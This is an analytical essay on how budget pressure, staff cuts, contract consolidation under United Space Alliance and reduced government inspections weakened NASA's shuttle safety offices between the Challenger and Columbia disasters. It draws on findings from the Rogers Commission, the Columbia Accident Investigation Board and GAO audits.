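# Budget pressure and NASA's safety organization before the Columbia disaster

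## What was NASA's shuttle safety organization for, and what did the Challenger accident change?

NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia on 1 February 2003. Columbia had launched from Kennedy Space Center in Florida on 16 January, and about 82 seconds after launch a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Some engineers worried about the strike while the crew was in orbit, but nobody on the ground established how bad the damage was. The wing failed during reentry, and the shuttle broke up over Texas, killing all seven people on board.

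The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (the Board), thirteen people led by Admiral Harold Gehman, spent nearly seven months investigating the loss of Columbia with about 120 investigators. They decided early on to look well beyond the foam. In *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, Gehman, Barry and colleagues (2003) thought the accident was probably not a random event and likely had something to do with NASA's budgets, history and culture. Members of Congress had also pressed them to examine human space flight at NASA broadly. In *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), published that August, the Board concluded that NASA's organizational culture had as much to do with the loss as the foam did. It also found that old habits had returned at NASA by the eve of the accident, including a "silent safety program".

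That phrase dates from the 1986 loss of another shuttle, Challenger. It describes a safety staff that is paid but does not question the decisions it is there to check.

### Who did what on the shuttle

The shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter with its own main engines, a large external tank and two solid rocket boosters. The Space Shuttle Program (the Program) was the part of NASA that ran the flights and held their budget. It had staff at headquarters in Washington and at three field centers. Johnson Space Center in Houston trained the crews, controlled the flights and, until the Challenger accident, housed the Program's managers. Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama was responsible for the boosters, the main engines and the tank. Kennedy Space Center assembled and launched the shuttle.

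NASA numbered its levels of shuttle management. Project offices at the centers, such as the booster office at Marshall, were Level III. The program office at Johnson was Level II, and the head of space flight at headquarters was Level I. News of a booster fault therefore had to pass from Marshall to Johnson and then to headquarters before it reached the people who approved a launch.

Companies under contract to NASA did most of the hands-on work on the shuttle. By the Board's count, these contractors had 28,394 people working on it in 1991, about seven times the 4,031 civil servants NASA itself employed on the shuttle. Much of the civil servants' work was checking what the contractors had done.

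The safety offices, which changed names several times and ended up as "Safety and Mission Assurance", were a further check on both. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, described three functions. Safety meant analyzing hazards and judging which risks were acceptable. Reliability meant working out whether a part would do its job, and what would happen if it didn't. Quality assurance covered inspections, procedures and the system for reporting problems.

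The reliability engineers sorted parts by the consequences of failure. A part was Criticality 1 if its failure alone would destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and Criticality 1R if that would happen only when both the part and its backup failed. Criticality 2 and 2R meant the loss of the mission, and Criticality 3 covered everything else. NASA could fly with a Criticality 1 part only under a waiver, a formal exception to its own rule that designs should be fail-safe. A manager who read "1R" on a form would reasonably think the part had a backup.

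Beyond this routine work, the Commission expected a safety office to act as a "watch dog" on engineering judgment. That is harder when safety staff report to the engineers they are supposed to check, as they did at Marshall, where the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware. Kennedy had many separate safety and quality units, most of them under supervisors whose job was to get the shuttle ready to fly. Johnson had plenty of safety engineers but lacked experts on Marshall's hardware. At headquarters, the Chief Engineer had overall responsibility and a staff of 20, one of whom spent a quarter of their time on shuttle reliability and quality, and another a tenth.

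### What the Rogers Commission found

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber O-ring that sealed a joint between two segments of the right-hand booster. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster motors, had argued with NASA managers over whether the seals would work in the cold, but the launch went ahead. The Commission concluded that NASA's management structure had let safety problems bypass key shuttle managers.

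After many hours of testimony, the Commission was surprised to realize that no witness had mentioned the safety staff or said what the reliability engineers or quality staff thought. No one had invited them to the teleconference between Marshall and Thiokol on 27 January, and they had no representative on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

Arnold Aldrich, the Program's manager, had described five failures of communication or organization behind the launch decision. The Commission traced four of them to faults in the safety system: weak rules for reporting problems, poor analysis of trends, wrong labels for how critical a part was, and the absence of safety staff from important discussions, namely the teleconference and those of the countdown team. The first three are more technical and in some ways more damning, because they concern the safety offices' own work.

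Until 1983, the project offices had to report all their problems and trends to Level II, except those involving hardware that was not critical to flight. NASA then cut the requirement back so far that it no longer covered flight safety problems. Martin Raines, Johnson's director of safety, reliability and quality assurance, submitted the change and later explained that the old rules had not been productive for an "operational" shuttle. During 1984 and 1985, Marshall sent its monthly problem lists to many recipients, but only one copy went to Johnson, to an engineer in the flight control division. After a 1985 flight returned with a badly eroded O-ring, Marshall put a launch constraint, a formal notice that a problem is serious enough to justify not launching, on the next six flights but told nobody outside Marshall.

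Flight records showed that O-ring problems became more common before the Challenger accident. In the first nine flights, engineers found one in-flight anomaly (NASA's formal class for a problem on a flight that someone must explain and close) in the O-rings of the booster's field joints, the kind of joint that failed on Challenger. More than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, had one. Marshall's reliability and quality assurance staff had not assembled the data, though their director, Wiley Bunn, conceded that they had it and that, properly assembled, it "just jumps off the page". The records also contained a likely cause. Technicians had doubled the pressure of a leak test on the joints, and the higher pressure sometimes blew holes through the putty that shielded the O-rings from hot gas.

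The field joint had been classified as Criticality 1 since 1982, but most of the problem paperwork at Thiokol and Marshall still listed it as 1R. Marshall's problem-tracking system still did so on 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *The Accident* (2003), later linked all this to pressure to keep up the flight schedule. Managers came to accept parts that performed below specification because earlier flights with the same defects had returned safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, and the Board drew on her 1996 book about Challenger.

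The Commission also attributed the weakness of the safety staff to a lack of resources. President Reagan had declared the shuttle "fully operational" in July 1982, after four flights, and NASA's leaders apparently took this to mean that routine flights would need less checking. Marshall's safety and quality offices shrank through attrition, and headquarters reorganized its own. Meanwhile, the flight rate rose, and so did the number of anomalies to track. A week after the accident, a NASA inspector named Huddleston told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that he was the only one left of five ranking inspectors, that NASA employed only about 90 quality control inspectors, and that it planned to cut further. These figures are one man's count, and the paper noted that no evidence tied the cuts to the explosion. But his complaint matches the Commission's finding that Marshall's safety workforce was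 falling while its work was growing.

The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) called NASA's safety programs "grossly inadequate" but mainly blamed poor technical decisions made over several years by top people at NASA and its contractors. In the committee's view, information about the faulty joint was widely available and had reached every level of shuttle management, so better reporting would not obviously have saved the crew. The Commission, by contrast, thought that a properly staffed safety organization might well have prevented the accident. The two views overlap, because the committee also faulted the safety staff, though more for failing to challenge others than for failing to report problems. The staff had never critiqued the engineers' explanation of the seal problem and had not given senior managers an independent view before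 launch.

### An office without direct authority

The Commission recommended a new headquarters office for safety, reliability and quality assurance, led by an Associate Administrator who would report directly to the NASA Administrator. The office would be independent of every other part of NASA, with "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency and enough staff to oversee the work.

NASA set up the office in July 1986 and hired George Rodney from the aerospace company Martin Marietta to run it. The Associated Press' *NASA Hires Safety Expert* (1986) reported that he would be in charge of all safety, reliability and quality functions at NASA. But the Board pointed out in 2003 that NASA never gave the office the direct authority that the Commission had asked for. The Johnson, Kennedy and Marshall centers each kept their own safety organization, which reported to the center's director.

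In practice, a safety engineer at Marshall worked for the head of Marshall, who was also responsible for the boosters. Rodney could set policy and carry out audits, and the center safety offices could go to him when they felt the need, but he was not their boss. The Commission had already noted that shuttle project managers felt more accountable to their centers than to the Program, and safety staff could be expected to feel the same way.

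Still, it was much better than what came before. NASA reported in about 1987 that it had taken reliability and quality assurance out of the engineering organizations at Marshall and Kennedy and joined them with safety under a new director at each center. It had also abolished the Chief Engineer's office, given the relevant functions to Rodney, and placed several astronauts in key safety posts. NASA also moved management of the Program from Johnson to headquarters. Under the new arrangement, described in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the project offices reported through a deputy director to the Program's director.

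Outside reviewers mostly approved of NASA's changes. While the shuttles were still grounded, the GAO (the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress) judged that NASA had in many cases gone further than the Rogers Commission asked. It cited, for example, a confidential channel for NASA and contractor staff to report dangers directly to the safety office. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 1987* credited NASA with re-establishing an independent safety function and urged it to maintain that function's support and resources. Congress had created this standing panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. The Rogers Commission found no sign that the panel had ever looked into the booster joint before the Challenger accident.

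The safety offices grew after the accident, but the available figures don't show by how many people. NASA said its civil servants in safety and quality work would increase by about 24 percent in 1987, and it expected an increase of about 35 percent in 1988. The workforce grew by two thirds in two years if the second increase came on top of the first, or by about a third if 35 percent was the running total. A proper before-and-after comparison isn't possible because the figures from before the accident (the 20 at headquarters, Huddleston's 90 inspectors) cover different groups of people.

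The shuttle flew again on 29 September 1988, 32 months after the Challenger accident. Around that time, the Los Angeles Times article *Can Effort Be Sustained?* reported doubts about how long the new rigor would last and quoted one person who was worried about "20 launches down the line".

### Who paid the checkers

A 1990 GAO audit, *Space Program Safety*, found a weakness in the recommendation that had more to do with funding than with reporting lines. The safety offices at NASA's centers had about $124 million for the 1990 fiscal year, roughly one percent of NASA's research and development budget. More than 90 percent of that money came from the projects the offices were supposed to oversee, or from the headquarters offices in charge of those projects. At Marshall, these sources supplied $12.3 million of the safety office's $13.4 million. Rodney's office supplied the remaining $1.1 million,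 which it had earmarked for specific tasks.

Johnson's director of safety, reliability and quality assurance had complained about this in a July 1989 memorandum to Rodney. "He who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity," he wrote, and he said the same arrangement had existed before Challenger. He told the auditors that at a recent conference every center except Goddard, which runs science missions, had favored central funding. Goddard's safety managers said they had never had trouble getting money, and that a project manager responsible for safety should pay for it.

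NASA's leaders agreed with Goddard. They argued that central funding would tempt project managers to treat safety as somebody else's job, and would require many more staff to administer. They also thought it healthy for safety offices to have to defend their requests, since money was always short. GAO agreed that project managers should be responsible for safety, and should control the much larger sums that went to contractors for it. But it did not think those managers should control funding for the people who checked them, and wanted the agency's top officials to make any trade-off between a project's needs and its oversight.

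GAO called the structure adequate overall and identified no instance in which the funding had made the safety office less effective. The closest case was at Johnson, where officials said that the space station project office had significantly underfunded safety work and then refused a request for more money. They had kept up what they called a "minimal" program only by using other funds over which they had some discretion.

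In early 1991, within months of GAO's report and less than three years after the shuttle's return to flight, NASA announced that it would save three to five percent a year in the shuttle budget over five years. The Board later attributed this to a perception that NASA had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and that many layers of inspection had produced a "bloated and costly safety program".

It is hard to say how fair this complaint about inspections was. The center safety offices were small, but inspections also involved a great many contractor staff. NASA planned to spend over $500 million on safety and quality work in 1990, mostly on the contractors' own efforts, and some layers of inspection may well have been redundant. The Board did not endorse the complaint or say who held that view.

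## How much was the shuttle program cut, and who decided it?

NASA set a small savings target for the shuttle in early 1991 and soon raised it. According to a review of shuttle costs by GAO (1995), a senior shuttle official at headquarters asked in January 1991 for 3 percent off recurring costs in each of the next two budgets. That August, the shuttle's director extended the 3 percent a year to 1996. In May 1992, NASA's acting deputy administrator ordered a review of every NASA program, which led to a further target for the shuttle of about 8 percent a year from 1994 to 1998. GAO said NASA sought these savings because budgets were tight and it wanted the money for other programs.

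NASA had little prospect of more money from outside. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), its budget was $14.31 billion in fiscal year 1993, $13.6 billion in 2000 and $14.87 billion in 2002 (federal fiscal years begin the previous October). After inflation, NASA's budget fell 13 percent over a period when the government's total discretionary spending grew by more than 25 percent. In 1990, a White House committee under the aerospace executive Norman Augustine had said that NASA was trying to do too much and needed real growth of about 10 percent a year. The Board calculated that this would have meant a budget of over $40 billion in 2000, about three times what NASA got. NASA kept nearly all its programs anyway and tried to run them for less.

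The shuttle program took far more than its share of the cuts. The president's request for it fell from $4,128 million in 1993 to $2,978 million in 1998, then rose to $3,208 million in 2003. The 2003 request was 22 percent lower in cash than the 1993 request, and the Board estimated the loss of purchasing power at about 40 percent. *Watching the CAIB at work*, by Foust, reports testimony that the shuttle was still NASA's largest program, with 23 percent of the agency's budget in 2002.

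The president requested a shuttle budget, Congress appropriated an amount, and NASA could then move money between activities during the year if its appropriations subcommittees agreed. The budgets below are the amounts after any such moves. The budgets and staff numbers come from the Board's tables, and the flight counts come from its budget chart. The column in 2002 dollars uses the inflation factors implied by the Board's table for NASA as a whole.

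| Fiscal year | Shuttle budget ($ million) | In 2002 dollars | Total workforce | Civil servants | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 4,053 | 4,832 | 30,091 | 3,781 | 7 |
| 1994 | 3,772 | 4,392 | 27,538 | 3,324 | 8 |
| 1995 | 3,155 | 3,596 | 25,346 | 2,959 | 6 |
| 1996 | 3,144 | 3,507 | 23,625 | 2,596 | 8 |
| 1997 | 2,961 | 3,238 | 19,476 | 2,195 | 8 |
| 1998 | 2,913 | 3,125 | 18,654 | 1,954 | 4 |
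| 1999 | 2,998 | 3,172 | 18,068 | 1,777 | 4 |
| 2000 | 2,984 | 3,116 | 17,851 | 1,786 | 4 |
| 2001 | 3,119 | 3,191 | 18,012 | 1,759 | 7 |
| 2002 | 3,270 | 3,270 | 17,462 | 1,718 | 4 |

### Checking the 40 percent

Gehman repeated the 40 percent figure to the Senate in September 2003 (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). But that figure doesn't follow from the Board's own tables.

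The shuttle program's budget request fell 33 percent between 1993 and 2002, after adjusting for inflation. NASA's 1993 budget was $14,310 million in nominal dollars and $17,060 million in 2002 dollars, which implies that prices rose by a factor of 1.19. The shuttle's 1993 request of $4,128 million was therefore worth about $4,921 million in 2002 dollars, compared with a 2002 request of $3,284 million. By the 2003 request, the drop was 36 percent, assuming 2 percent inflation for the additional year.

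An earlier starting year can produce a cut of 40 percent. The Board's chart of the shuttle budget begins in 1991 and has labels for losses of 40 and 45 percent. *NASA's Space Shuttle Program* (Morgan and Jacobs 2003), a summary for the Congressional Research Service, gave the 1992 request as $4,312.5 million. GAO found that shuttle operating costs fell by 8.5 percent in cash and 12.3 percent after inflation between 1992 and 1994, which implies that prices rose by about 4 percent in those two years. On that basis, the 1992 request was worth about $5,240 million in 2002 dollars, and the fall to 2003 was almost exactly 40 percent. The match may be a coincidence, and the period is eleven years rather than ten. The fall is only 36 percent when measured from what Congress appropriated for 1992, which was about $286 million less than the request.

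A different price index could also explain it. Prices in that index would have to rise by about 2.6 percent a year from 1993 to 2003, compared with about 2 percent in the NASA-wide table. The chart came from NASA's Office of Space Flight and the table from NASA and the White House budget office, so they may not have used the same index, and the Board didn't say whether they did.

A more serious problem is that the budgets for 1993 and 2003 don't cover the same things. GAO reported that in 1995 NASA moved about $243 million of costs, including payload operations and support for staff and buildings at the centers, from the shuttle's operations line to other parts of its budget. The Los Angeles Times (1994) put the drop in shuttle funding for 1995 at $360 million, while the Board's table shows a drop of $617 million. The difference, $257 million, is close to GAO's figure. Subtracting $243 million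 from the 1993 request reduces the fall between 1993 and 2003 to about 32 percent.

So it is safer to say that the shuttle program's budget was cut by about a third than by 40 percent. That is still more than twice the percentage cut for NASA as a whole, and most of it happened by 1997.

A cancelled project accounts for some of the early fall, but less than the Board thought. Congress cut $417 million from the shuttle request for 1994. In a footnote to its report, the Board attributed this primarily to the end of the Advanced Solid Rocket Motor, a planned new motor for the boosters. Morgan and Jacobs went through the congressional committee reports and found that the motor accounted for only $155.5 million, about 40 percent of the cut. Another $200 million came from shuttle operations, and most of the rest from spare parts.

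### Fewer people, and for a while as many flights

Between 1993 and 2002, the shuttle workforce fell by 42 percent, from 30,091 to 17,462. Contractors cut their shuttle staff by 40 percent. NASA cut its shuttle civil servants by 55 percent, partly because it was handing operations over to a single company. At headquarters, the number of shuttle civil servants fell from 120 to 12. The headquarters figure somewhat overstates the loss, because NASA moved the program's management back to Johnson Space Center in February 1996. But Johnson's own shuttle civil service staff fell from 1,248 in 1995 to 958 in 1997, so the headquarters jobs were not simply transferred there.

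Some of the early savings were painless. NASA had been budgeting for up to ten flights a year but had never launched more than eight, so planning for seven saved money on paper. GAO found that NASA had cut $2.9 billion, or 22 percent, from its projected needs for 1992 to 1995, but that actual operating costs had fallen by only 8.5 percent between 1992 and 1994. (The Board's statement that NASA cut operating costs by 21 percent from 1991 to 1994 was probably also a comparison with projections, since NASA measured savings that way at the time.) More than half of the $2.9 billion came from using less contract labor. Another $458 million came from reserves held for unforeseen changes.

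In early 1995, according to the Board, the shuttle program's expected needs over five years exceeded its likely budget by $2.5 billion. A NASA review concluded that the agency could cut another 5,900 people without compromising safety. The Board described this as just under 13 percent of the workforce, but by its own table it was 23 percent of the 25,346 people then working on the shuttle. Over the next two years, the workforce fell by almost exactly 5,900.

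A defender of the cuts could point out that the shuttle was also flying less. NASA flew 37 missions from 1993 to 1997 and 23 from 1998 to 2002, a drop of 38 percent. The budget after inflation fell by only 19 percent between the two periods, so the budget per flight rose from about $530 million to $690 million in 2002 dollars. The number of workers per flight also rose.

Flying the shuttle less often didn't save much money, because many of the workers and facilities were needed whether it flew four times a year or eight. GAO noted that a 1976 estimate, which assumed 572 flights, had put the average cost of a flight at $53 million in 1995 dollars. The eight flights planned for 1995 averaged $336 million each. The shuttle was also becoming more expensive to maintain as it aged.

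The timing doesn't support the defense either. NASA flew eight missions in 1994 with 27,538 people and eight in 1997 with 19,476, 29 percent fewer. The flight rate didn't halve until 1998, after most of the staff cuts.

NASA headquarters tried to move functions between the three human space flight centers or close one of them. The centers, their aerospace contractors and the members of Congress from their states resisted. The Board likened this to an "iron triangle", political scientists' term for an alliance of officials, interest groups and congressional subcommittees that protects a program. A lesser site, the Yellow Creek rocket motor facility, did close, and Morgan and Jacobs recorded a saving of $53 million in 1996 from the closure. But the three centers stayed open, and the payroll was the largest expense left to cut.

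NASA cut its agency-wide staff by a quarter by not replacing people who left, offering early retirement and paying buyouts, which are cash bonuses for leaving. It also froze hiring for most of the decade. These methods avoid layoffs but largely let employees decide who goes, and those who leave may not be the ones a program can spare. NASA told the Senate in March 2000 that five years of this had led to "serious skill imbalances". Its leaders stopped the downsizing before reaching their agency-wide target of 17,500 employees and promised several hundred new hires at the human space flight centers. The shuttle program's civil service workforce didn't recover, falling from 1,786 in 2000 to 1,718 in 2002.

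### Who made the decisions

After 1994, the White House and NASA's leaders made the big cuts to the shuttle program, which were already in the budget requests that went to Congress. From 1995 to 2002, Congress reduced those requests by a net $323 million, or slightly more than 1 percent, and NASA itself asked for over a third of that reduction.

President Clinton's first budget, issued in April 1993, cut $3.8 billion from the $22.8 billion that NASA had planned to spend on the shuttle from 1993 to 1998, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. The plan for NASA as a whole was $16 billion lower over five years, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Reinventing NASA* (1994), and Congress then cut another $700 million from the 1994 request. The Congressional Budget Office had already warned in 1993 that better management was unlikely to save enough to cover further cuts, and that a smaller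 budget would ultimately mean a smaller program. By 1995, the administration was planning for a NASA budget of only $13 billion by the end of the century, the American Institute of Physics reported. GAO's *NASA Budget Gap* (1995) found that NASA had in some cases accepted higher program risk to reduce its planned spending, such as a greater risk of delays in the shuttle program.

According to the Board, the White House Office of Management and Budget ruled in 1994 that NASA had to cover any International Space Station overruns entirely from its human space flight budget. The shuttle was the only other large item in that budget. NASA had made the station its top priority after 1993, so when the station cost more than planned, the shuttle was the obvious place to find the money.

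The Board wrote that the shuttle budget had been "repeatedly raided" for the station. Its list of transfers bears out the "repeatedly", but the sums were mostly modest:

- In 1997, NASA transferred $190 million.
- In 1998, Congress moved $50 million at NASA's request, and NASA moved another $15 million.
- In 1999, NASA deferred two shuttle flights and gave the $32 million it saved to the station.
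- In 2000, NASA transferred $15.3 million.

These transfers add up to about $300 million over four years, or 2.5 percent of the shuttle's budget in that time. Most of the fall in the budget came before the first transfer, so the transfers can't have caused much of it. The 1994 rule may have mattered more earlier in the budget process, when officials were drawing up the next year's requests and knew that the station and the shuttle had to fit under the same ceiling. The published tables don't show how much the shuttle lost that way. In its 2002 budget, NASA still planned to offset growth in the station's costs with cuts to station hardware and to other human space flight programs.

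Daniel Goldin, an aerospace executive, ran NASA from April 1992 to November 2001, longer than anyone before him. His motto was "faster, better, cheaper". He admired W. Edwards Deming, a management thinker who had made his name in postwar Japan, and took from him the idea that a headquarters should set the direction and leave the rest to its operating units. Deming also held that the people who do the work should be the ones responsible for its quality, and that checks and balances inside an organization were unnecessary and sometimes harmful. This was quite a radical view for NASA, which relied on civil servants to check contractors.

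Goldin had reasons for wanting change. Goldin (1997), in *Statement of Daniel S. Goldin*, cited a 1992 GAO survey that found average cost growth of 77 percent on NASA's programs, and said the agency had since reversed its overruns. He also brought Russia into the space station in 1993, which probably saved the station. But he saw the shuttle mainly as something that tied up engineers he wanted for the station and, eventually, for Mars. He dismissed warnings that cuts would affect shuttle safety, telling an audience at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 1994, "I think that's a bunch of crap."

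The first savings targets were set before Goldin took over NASA, and the White House set the budget totals. Goldin's role was to insist that NASA could stay within those totals without giving anything up.

Congress directed some of NASA's spending through earmarks, items that individual members add to a budget for their own purposes. In October 2001, Goldin complained to a House subcommittee chairman that the bills for 2002 contained about 140 earmarks, which would take $540 million from existing NASA programs. He said many had nothing to do with NASA's mission. Gehman later told senators that most earmarks were additions, and that their main effect was to make NASA's budget look bigger than it was, according to Cowing. Earmarks seem to have taken little from the shuttle's own budget line. However, Columbia's last flight was a science mission that Congress had pushed for and NASA had resisted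 for several years, and Board member John Logsdon called the whole flight an earmark, SpaceRef reported.

### Money for safety upgrades

Operating costs were hard to reduce further, so NASA and the White House kept the budget level in the later 1990s by putting off improvements. In *Panelist Faults NASA Cutbacks*, a Washington Post article, Pianin (2003) reported that the Board member drafting this part of its report blamed the budget cuts for postponed upgrades, decaying facilities and reductions in safety staff. Spending on shuttle upgrades fell from $454.5 million in 1994 to $175.2 million in 1999, then rose to $379.5 million in 2002.

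Some of the cuts were due to uncertainty about how long the shuttle would fly. It makes little sense to spend heavily on a vehicle that is about to be retired, and between 1986 and 2002 the planned date for replacing the shuttle moved from 2002 to 2006, then to 2012, and then to 2020 or later. NASA spent $1.3 billion on two experimental craft, the X-33 and X-34, and abandoned both in 2001 before either had flown. In 1995 an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, recommended freezing the shuttle's design and saving the money for its successor. NASA halted a number of upgrades, but reversed that decision a year later.

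By mid-1999, Goldin had changed his position. He wrote to the White House that the country faced a "Space Launch Crisis" and that the 2000 budget for upgrades was too small to improve safety significantly. According to Morgan and Jacobs, the House of Representatives had wanted to cut $150 million from the shuttle that year, saying it could not accommodate more money for upgrades. The final bill instead added $25 million for urgent safety upgrades.

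The White House then proposed a "safety upgrades initiative" for 2001, but it was short-lived. In its 2002 budget request, NASA planned to spend $1.836 billion on upgrades over five years. A year later, the five-year plan was down to $1.220 billion, a cut of 34 percent. The Board attributed the cut mainly to rising operating costs under a fixed total. NASA was using money meant for safety upgrades to maintain the existing shuttles and their ground facilities.

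At least some of the lost money had been going to safety upgrades that were in trouble. In its 2003 budget, which appears in SpaceRef's *FY 2003 Budget*, the White House rated the upgrades "Ineffective" because of large cost overruns and delays. NASA had already cancelled one of them, an electric power unit, and Congress took $50 million out of the 2002 budget as a result.

The shuttle program's buildings fared worse. At Kennedy, NASA put up nets and a second roof inside the Vehicle Assembly Building to protect the shuttle from concrete falling from the ceiling. NASA asked the White House for $600 million in the 2002 budget to repair its shuttle facilities and got nothing, though Congress added $25 million for the Vehicle Assembly Building.

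In November 2002, two months before Columbia's last launch, NASA moved money from a program to develop new launch technology to the shuttle and the space station. It now planned to fly the shuttle until at least 2010, and asked for $281.4 million in its 2004 budget to begin extending the shuttle's life.

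## How did the cuts change the offices that checked safety?

From 1995, NASA spent less on checking the shuttle by employing fewer people to do it and handing much of the job to the companies whose work needed checking. As before, the shuttle program paid for its own safety staff, but it now had less money to do so.

An advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft made the case for these changes in a report published in March 1995. As the Board later quoted it, the committee thought the shuttle had become "a mature and reliable system", "about as safe as today's technology will provide". It reasoned that a mature vehicle needed considerably less oversight. The committee recommended putting shuttle operations under a single company and told NASA to "restructure and reduce" its safety, reliability and quality assurance staff "without reducing safety".

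NASA was managing 86 contracts with 56 firms, and Kraft's committee thought this blurred the lines of communication and left responsibility too diffuse. The concern was reasonable on safety grounds as well as financial ones. Reports of O-ring damage had been lost between organizations before the Challenger accident, and involving fewer organizations would leave fewer points where that could happen.

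The claim that the shuttle was mature was much weaker, and the Safety Panel disputed it at the time. The Board considered the shuttle still a developmental vehicle, whose engineers needed to understand the anomalies from each mission. It thought that after NASA accepted Kraft's description of the shuttle as mature, the agency stopped giving those anomalies continual attention and began to monitor its contractors from a distance.

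### Management returns to Houston

Meanwhile, Goldin was moving program management out of headquarters. In February 1996 he made Johnson Space Center the "lead center" for the shuttle, which gave it authority over the funding and management of shuttle work at Marshall and Kennedy. Johnson had held this role before the Challenger accident, so the move undid one of the reforms made after the accident.

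Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle program at headquarters, said that moving its management elsewhere was a safety issue. He argued that NASA had managed the shuttle from headquarters for ten years without a mishap and had no reason to go back. That record was weaker evidence than he suggested, since NASA had also flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle under the earlier structure. However, the Rogers Commission had found faults in that structure. Goldin listened to O'Connor's objections several times but went ahead with the move, and O'Connor resigned.

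The Board found that moving the Program's management from headquarters to Johnson revived some of the old rivalry between the centers, because long-serving staff at Marshall did not easily accept direction from Johnson. The move also meant that Johnson's safety office reported to the director of the center that ran the Program. Goldin's successor, Sean O'Keefe, moved the Program's management back to headquarters in 2002, and O'Connor returned that year as NASA's head of safety and mission assurance. NASA had therefore formally reversed this change before Columbia's last flight, but it had not reversed the changes to contracts and inspections.

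### One company for most of the work

The two largest shuttle operations contractors, Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, formed a joint venture, United Space Alliance, to bid for the single contract that Kraft had recommended. NASA chose the venture without a competition in November 1995 and signed the Space Flight Operations Contract on 1 October 1996. The Board valued the contract at about $12.8 billion over eight years, including a later extension.

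United Space Alliance took over inspecting and modifying the orbiters, installing their engines, assembling the boosters and attaching the external tank. It also trained astronauts and planned missions. NASA still owned the shuttles, managed the overall process for keeping them safe, audited the company and decided whether to launch.

Under the earlier contracts, NASA had covered a company's costs and added a negotiated profit, which gave the company little reason to economize. Under the new one, United Space Alliance earned fees for its performance on measures such as safety, on-time launches and successful landings. It could not earn any of these fees until it had passed a series of safety "gates". It also received 35 percent of any savings it made, and NASA kept the rest.

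A company that receives a share of savings is rewarded equally for buying a better tool and for dropping an inspection. The gates were meant to keep safety ahead of savings, but they could work only if someone noticed a problem. If a technician skips a check on a part that happens to be sound, nothing goes wrong and the saving looks genuine. NASA also had less reason to question the savings because it kept nearly two thirds of the money.

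The savings fell well short of the forecasts. In 1996 supporters of the contract predicted that it would save $500 million to $1 billion a year by the early 2000s, but one estimate the Board cited put the total savings for the first six years at just over $1 billion. The forecasts had assumed that United Space Alliance would take over all the shuttle contracts. Marshall and its contractors successfully resisted, and kept the contracts for the main engines, the boosters and the external tank, which shed the foam that struck Columbia's wing.

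The Board found no evidence that consolidating some of the contracts under one company had by itself added technical risk. The Safety Panel had reached a similar conclusion in November 1996, when the contract was only weeks old. The Board was more concerned about the responsibilities that NASA had transferred along with the contracts. In its view, the transfer complicated an already complex organization and made communication harder. Experienced NASA engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over monitoring contracts. The Board concluded that NASA had come to rely on United Space Alliance and its subcontractors to find, track and fix problems.

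### Watching the work and auditing the records

NASA described the change as a move from "oversight" to "insight". Under oversight, a NASA inspector checks the hardware at set points in a job and accepts or rejects the work. Under insight, the contractor inspects its own work, and NASA reviews the contractor's records and performance figures.

When a technician tightens a bolt on a fuel line, an inspector standing alongside can see that the bolt is the wrong type or that the wrench slipped. An auditor who reads the paperwork a month later sees only a signature and a number. But the auditor can compare thousands of jobs and notice that one team makes far more mistakes than the others, which an inspector watching a single bolt could not. In a factory that makes the same part all day, an audit might well be the more useful check.

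NASA was trying to align its inspections with ISO 9000 and 9001, international quality-management standards originally intended for manufacturing plants, but shuttle work was not much like factory work. A NASA technician might perform a particular procedure three or four times a year, whereas an airline mechanic might do one dozens of times a week, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *A Look Ahead* (2003). With so few repetitions, an auditor has little chance of spotting a trend.

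Audits also depend on good records. After the accident, a team of 445 engineers and quality staff from NASA and its contractors reviewed about 16,500 work documents from two shuttle flights and Columbia's latest overhaul. They rated the documents 99.75 percent accurate, and none of the technical or clerical errors they listed had contributed to the accident. But they also found 310 cases of paperwork with unfinished steps, which at least three layers of reviewers should have caught. The Board considered this a potentially significant oversight.

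### Fewer inspections and hardly any rejections

After the operations contract began, Kennedy cut its mandatory government inspections by more than 80 percent. The Board reported that Marshall's government inspection points fell from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002, a drop of 72 percent. Inspections by Marshall's contractors fell from 821,000 to 461,000, a drop of 44 percent. Contractors did about 17 inspections for every government inspection in 1990 and about 34 in 2002.

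The operations contract can't explain the fall at Marshall, because Marshall had kept its own contracts separate from that contract. NASA made similar cuts at most of its centers, and the Board wrote that the human space flight program as a whole had cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. NASA also flew only four missions in fiscal year 2002, down from seven in 1993. The drop in flights might account for much of the fall in the contractors' inspections, but it isn't enough to explain the fall in the government's.

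Technicians at Kennedy had to document about 730,000 tasks to prepare one shuttle for flight. After the 80 percent cut in inspections, nearly all the tasks rated Criticality 1, 1R or 2 were still inspected, so protection did not necessarily fall by 80 percent. The Board thought NASA had drawn up its list of required inspections well, but NASA didn't routinely review it. By 2003 the list included some unnecessary inspections and left out numerous critical items.

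Kennedy also had too few people to add useful inspections. Two years before Columbia's last launch, staff asked for a final review of each main engine before it was sent for installation. Managers repeatedly refused because they didn't have enough people, and NASA's quality personnel did an informal review instead. Nearly everyone the Board interviewed at Kennedy said the inspection process was inadequate and difficult to expand.

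Kennedy's remaining inspections led to only 20 recorded rejections out of 141,127 inspections between October 2000 and March 2003, or about one in 7,000. Either the contractor's work was almost perfect or inspectors were finding faults and not recording them. Technicians and inspectors told the Board they doubted the figure.

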